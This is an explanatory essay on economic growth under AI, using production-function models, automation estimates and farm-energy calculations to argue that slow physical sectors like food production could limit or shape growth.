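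| Use of electricity | kWh per kilogram of wheat | Cost at 4 cents per kWh | Cost at 1 cent per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making nitrogen fertiliser | 0.3 | 1.2 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Removing salt from seawater for irrigation | 3.5 | 14 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Growing the wheat under lamps | 500 | $20 | $5 |

For wheat grown under lamps to match a price of 20 cents a kilogram, electricity would have to cost no more than 0.04 cents per kWh. Lovat and colleagues think vertical farms might eventually convert 10 per cent of their electricity into plant matter instead of 2 per cent. A kilogram of wheat would then take 100 kWh, and electricity would still have to cost no more than 0.2 cents per kWh. But at 1 cent per kWh, the electricity for a kilogram of lettuce would cost about 12 cents, leaving the farm some money for equipment and rent.

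Cheaper electricity would lower the cost of microbial protein less than its electricity use suggests. In Fasihi and colleagues' estimates for 2030, electricity accounts for about €1.60 of the €4.30 cost of a kilogram of protein at the cheapest sites. Free electricity would still leave €2.70, mostly for tanks and other equipment, so the protein would cost more than soy until the factories became cheaper.

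## How slow physical sectors limit growth in the whole economy

Free electricity would not make microbial protein cheap if the tanks stayed expensive. Many economists expect a similar limit on growth in the whole economy if AI makes mental work very cheap while physical work stays slow. How tight that limit is depends on how well extra mental work can replace physical work, and on how long people have to do the physical work themselves.

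### A formula for cognitive and physical work

Economists often study such questions with a constant-elasticity production function. For cognitive and physical work, it is

*Y* = (*aC*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*P*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is total output, *C* is the amount of cognitive work and *P* is the amount of physical work. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of cognitive work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily businesses swap one kind of work for the other. If physical work becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to cognitive work, businesses use about 10σ per cent less physical work for each unit of cognitive work, or about 3 per cent less when σ is 0.3. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *C*^*a* × *P*^(1 − *a*).

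Suppose cognitive and physical work have equal weights and every quantity starts at 1. AI then multiplies cognitive work by 100, while physical work stays fixed. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, output rises to the square root of 100, which is 10. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so output rises only to 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. At 0.3, even infinite cognitive work would raise output only to 2^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.35.

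| Elasticity | Output if cognitive work doubles | Output if it rises 100-fold | Output if it is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | Infinite |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

In the bottom row, the first doubling of cognitive work provides about 70 per cent of all the growth that more of it could ever bring.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They base it on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which average about 0.3 in one large review and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in more recent studies. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated a much higher elasticity of 1.7 between tractors and labour. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for both high and low substitution, because a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but one task is a poor replacement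 for another. For example, a tractor can replace people with hoes, since both prepare the same field, but extra ploughing can't make up for a missing harvest.

The history of computers suggests that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, because the price of computing fell faster than businesses found uses for more of it.

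However, better machines could change the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put it at no more than one today but expect it to rise if AI lets machines do most human jobs. In their extreme case, robots can do every human job, and output is the sum of what machines and people produce. Growth then depends mainly on how many new machines each machine can build in a year, as in Binder's calculations of an industrial explosion.

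### What automation has added to farm productivity

Jones and Tonetti first used their model to explain past growth. They treat each sector as a set of tasks, all essential, and assume that firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. To estimate when machines took over tasks, they used OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model that searches for sources and writes reports, to list 100 or more tasks that a sector has needed for generations. On a farm, these would include tilling soil and planting seed. The language model then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at different dates.

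It estimated that machines did less than half of farm tasks in 1950. Since then they have taken over about 2.0 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the number of tasks left to people halves every 35 years.

A farm gains nothing at the moment it switches a task to a machine, because it switches when the costs are equal. It gains later, as machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti express this as

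TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × machines' lead over people

Growth in a sector's total factor productivity (TFP) equals a baseline rate plus the capital share times the machines' lead. The baseline covers gains that don't depend on replacing workers, probably including better seed. The capital share is the part of the sector's income that goes to owners of machines, buildings and land. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. For American farming from 1950 to 2021, the baseline was 1.5 per cent a year, the capital share was 0.57 and the machines' lead was 3.2 points, so TFP grew by 1.5 + 0.57 × 3.2, or 3.3 per cent a year.

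Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their existing tasks but had never taken over another one.

| Sector | Remaining human tasks automated each year, % | TFP growth, % a year | Year automation stops | Growth lost, at least, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1950 | 28 |
| All private business | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1950 | 87 |
| Shops | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1987 | 50 |
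| Motor vehicles | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1987 | 57 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.2 | 12.8 | 1987 | 20 |

If automation had stopped in 1950, private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth. The tasks people still did would have increasingly limited output, so further improvements in the old machines would have added almost nothing.

Without automation, agriculture would have lost 0.9 percentage points of productivity growth a year, almost as much as private business, which would have lost 1.0. The loss is only 28 per cent of agriculture's growth, a smaller share than in private business, because farm productivity grew almost three times as fast.

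These results depend heavily on the language model's dates. If those dates overstate the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead over people would fall from 3.2 percentage points to 0.7 in farming, and from 3.6 to 0.1 in private business. An error that large is quite possible, because even the well-recorded spread of the tractor has very different dates depending on whether one counts farms or horsepower. In their published instructions, Jones and Tonetti ask the language model to consider the share of farms, which would date the automation of ploughing later than horsepower figures would. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, but that would not correct an error the language model makes every time.

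### Growth of 2.5 per cent or an explosion

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks. Some of these are research tasks, so the machines produce more ideas.

In one projection, machines keep improving at the pace they have had across private business since 1950, and annual growth in income per person rises from 2.0 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. By 2060, people are 13 per cent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

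In the other scenario, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. A real economy would run into some other limit before then. If people always had to do 3 per cent of the tasks, income would never become infinite, and growth would eventually fall to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

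Both projections come from the same model and differ in how fast machines improve. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, growth eventually explodes if machines start by taking over more than 1.75 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Their estimate for private business is just below that, at 1.7 per cent, but a rate just above the threshold would lead to an explosion only after many centuries.

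A simpler calculation shows why even very capable AI might add little at first. If AI performed tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 per cent. Doing the same for software alone, which is 2 per cent of GDP, would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from a later essay by Jones, in which replacing half of all inputs also raises GDP by 19 per cent. The same formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

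Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show a later run of the model that raises the fast projection to 13 per cent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent by then. Its main objection is that a low elasticity ties growth to the slow pace at which people improve only while people do the weak-link tasks. The post predicts that robots will be as capable as a typical worker around 2030, after which the weak links would be things like energy.

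The objection is sound. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, and the same is true of Jones and Tonetti's own model. The date is doubtful, though, because robots still can't do most ordinary kitchen work and companies would have to build them in huge numbers. If yearly output of humanoid robots doubled every year from about 50,000 in 2026, it would reach only 800,000 in 2030.

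### Whether people could remain a permanent weak link

Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that AI will eventually be able to take over every essential job. He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. He assumes that AI can do any task with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

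Suppose that only people harvest crops and AI does everything else. As computing grows, everything else expands, but the harvest doesn't. If the harvest is a bottleneck, an extra tonne becomes more and more valuable until it is worth more than the computing needed to harvest it, however much that takes. Machines then begin to harvest. People may continue to pick beside them, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

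Once AI can do all bottleneck work, total output grows as fast as computing does. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, though Restrepo finds that their total pay would be no lower than before AGI if labour and computing were the only scarce inputs. He includes feeding people and delivering goods in bottleneck work, but classes hospitality as supplementary. AI could therefore run farms and food deliveries while people still waited at tables.

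Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that as people become richer, wages rise, and a robot that was once too expensive becomes cheaper than a worker even if its price never falls. Neither argument includes an estimate of how long this would take. Restrepo also combines computing and energy into a single input that controls and powers any machine, so the analysis leaves out the time needed to build a harvester or grow an orchard.

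Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the possibility that physical work needs far more computing than cognitive work, in line with Moravec's paradox. In Bara's example, the number of years until AI can take over a kind of work is

*t* = ln(*αL*/*Q*)/*g*

Here *α* is the computing needed to do an hour of human work, *L* is the number of hours people work in a year, *Q* is the computing available in the first year and *g* is its growth rate. Bara measures computing in basic arithmetic operations and sets *L* at 10^9 hours and *Q* at 10^22 operations. An hour of cognitive work needs 10^14 operations and an hour of physical work needs 10^21. Replacing all the physical work therefore takes 10^30 operations a year, or 10^8 times the computing available at the start. If *g* is 0.2, computing takes ln(10^8)/0.2, or 92 years, to grow that much.

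The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. Restrepo's figures for the world's computing capacity imply rates of about 0.26 from 1980 to 2007 and 0.43 from 2007 to 2023.

| Growth rate of computing | Increase each year, % | Years until AI can do the cognitive work | Years until AI can do the physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22 | 11.5 | 92 |
| 0.26 | 30 | 9 | 71 |
| 0.43 | 54 | 5 | 43 |
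| 0.8 | 123 | 3 | 23 |

More efficient robot software would also bring the date forward. Bara's estimates of the computing needed to control a robot span a factor of 1,000, and the example uses a figure near the top of that range. With a figure 1,000 times lower, the date would come 35 years earlier at a growth rate of 0.2.

Two other inputs look wrong, and correcting them moves the estimate in opposite directions. Bara uses 10^22 operations as the world's computing capacity for a whole year, but estimates of that size, including Restrepo's 10^21, are per second. At 10^22 operations per second, the yearly total is about 3 × 10^29, which would cut the 92 years to about six. The second input, 10^9 hours, is the work of only half a million people. If the world's 900 million farm workers each worked 2,000 hours a year, replacing them would need 1,800 times as much computing. With both corrections,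 AI would have enough computing for all farm work in 43 years at a growth rate of 0.2, or 11 years at 0.8.

These dates show only when there would be enough computing, and somebody would still have to build the robots. But Bara's basic point holds even after the corrections, because physical work would still become affordable to automate much later than cognitive work.

Bara also considers an essential physical task that machines can never do. At an elasticity of 1, with equal weights, the economy keeps growing at half the rate of computing, or 10 per cent a year in the example, even if physical work never increases. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth stops once output is 35 per cent above its starting level. Growth could therefore be very fast or almost zero even if machines can never do the task, depending on the elasticity, which economists can estimate only from past machines.

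### Moving workers to the jobs that remain

The calculation behind the 19 per cent gain assumes that everyone stays in their old job. Binder argues that production could grow 20-fold if people were needed for only one task in 20, but that growth depends on people moving to that task.

A simple example is an economy with 100 workers, five on each of 20 equally important tasks. If machines become able to do unlimited amounts of 19 of these tasks, 95 workers are freed. The table shows how much output rises as more of them move to the remaining task. The middle column uses Binder's assumption that every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each task.

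| Freed workers who move | Output with fixed amounts of each task | Output at an elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.6 |
| One in ten | 2.9 | 10 |
| Half | 10.5 | 38 |
| All | 20 | 72 |

Whether workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones matters much more than the exact elasticity. Even with a low elasticity, output can still expand hugely if they all move, but automating 95 per cent of tasks raises it less than fourfold if none do.

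Binder's reply is convincing when people can learn the remaining work quickly and do it where they live. Feeding a cable through a machine or clearing a jam might meet those conditions in a large factory town. He adds that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks too by the time the economy had grown 20-fold. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years.

Retraining reduces the gain because new workers take time to become productive, and some jobs, such as repairing refrigeration equipment, take years to learn. If half the freed workers moved but each did only half as much as an experienced worker, output in the middle column would rise 5.75-fold instead of 10.5-fold. In Restrepo's model, each group of people can do only certain kinds of work. Binder's reply corresponds to the case where one skill is enough for every task, while at the other extreme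 each task needs its own skill and nobody can move.

Location can limit a workforce more than skill does. Suppose an apple-growing county has 2,000 pickers and 8,000 other workers. Even if all the others took up picking, the county would have only five times as many pickers, unless outsiders came and found somewhere to live. The pickers would also all have to be there in the same few weeks, and a crew 20 times as large would need 20 times as many apples to keep everyone equally busy.

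Forethought estimates that an inflow of office workers would double output, far less than Binder's 20-fold expansion. This is partly because Forethought's estimate describes an earlier stage, when AI has replaced office workers but people still do the physical jobs. Binder's expansion is possible only after robots have also taken over most physical tasks. Until then, freed office workers could relieve a shortage of pickers or warehouse staff, but there would be too few of them to multiply output many times over.

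### How much food adds to national output

Hulten's theorem gives a quick estimate of what better farming would add to the whole economy. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that, in a competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one sector raises total output by that gain multiplied by the sector's sales as a share of GDP. This works because a product's price shows what buyers would pay for a little more of it.

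Economists often measure large productivity gains in natural logarithms, so a doubling counts as ln 2, or 0.69. In a sector with sales worth 1 per cent of GDP, doubling productivity therefore adds about 0.7 per cent to total output. American farms' sales are roughly 1.4 per cent of GDP, if the proportions of the food dollar apply to all farm products. Doubling their productivity would add about 1 per cent, or half a year of ordinary American growth.

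Slow growth in farming would not necessarily hold back the rest of the economy much either. In the production function, a growing economy needs more of every input, but people can eat only so much. If the income elasticity of demand for food is 0.3, a tenfold rise in incomes would only double that demand. Feeding people is essential, as Restrepo says, but in an economy that is building robots, food production need not grow nearly as fast as steel or electricity production.

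Land can limit growth in a similar way. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land and other natural resources always receive 5 per cent of income, a fully automated economy grows 20 times as fast as its technology improves, so technological progress of 1 per cent a year would bring 20 per cent growth. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and everything else, which is too optimistic for wheat because growing it under lamps is so expensive.

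A slow food system would hold back growth mainly by keeping workers from other jobs. In the United States, farming, food and related industries employ about one worker in ten, so releasing all of them would increase the workforce elsewhere by about 11 per cent. In countries where more than half of workers farm, releasing them would more than double the workforce elsewhere.

Hulten's theorem is a poor guide to what would happen if the food supply failed, because it uses the price of food when there is plenty, and that price rises steeply in a shortage. The table compares the theorem with the production function, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between food and everything else. The comparison assumes that food starts at 1 per cent of spending and that no imports or stocks make up the loss.

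| Change in food supply | Effect on total output by Hulten's theorem, % | Effect by the production function, % |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Halves | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Falls by 80 per cent | −1.6 | −14 |
| Falls by 90 per cent | −2.3 | −39 |

Losing food therefore reduces GDP by much more than gaining the same proportion raises it. Even the losses in the last column are far too small for a severe shortage, because hungry people cannot work normally and GDP doesn't count deaths. Jones makes the same point about AI risks in general, arguing that weak links delay the benefits but damage to a single link can do great harm.

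Past disruptions did less harm because people could switch to other foods or shops. When COVID-19 closed American pork plants in 2020, shoppers could buy chicken, and when a cyberattack stopped one wholesaler's orders in 2025, many could go to another shop. A worldwide fertiliser shortage would be much harder to compensate for, because it would reduce the harvests of most major crops at once.
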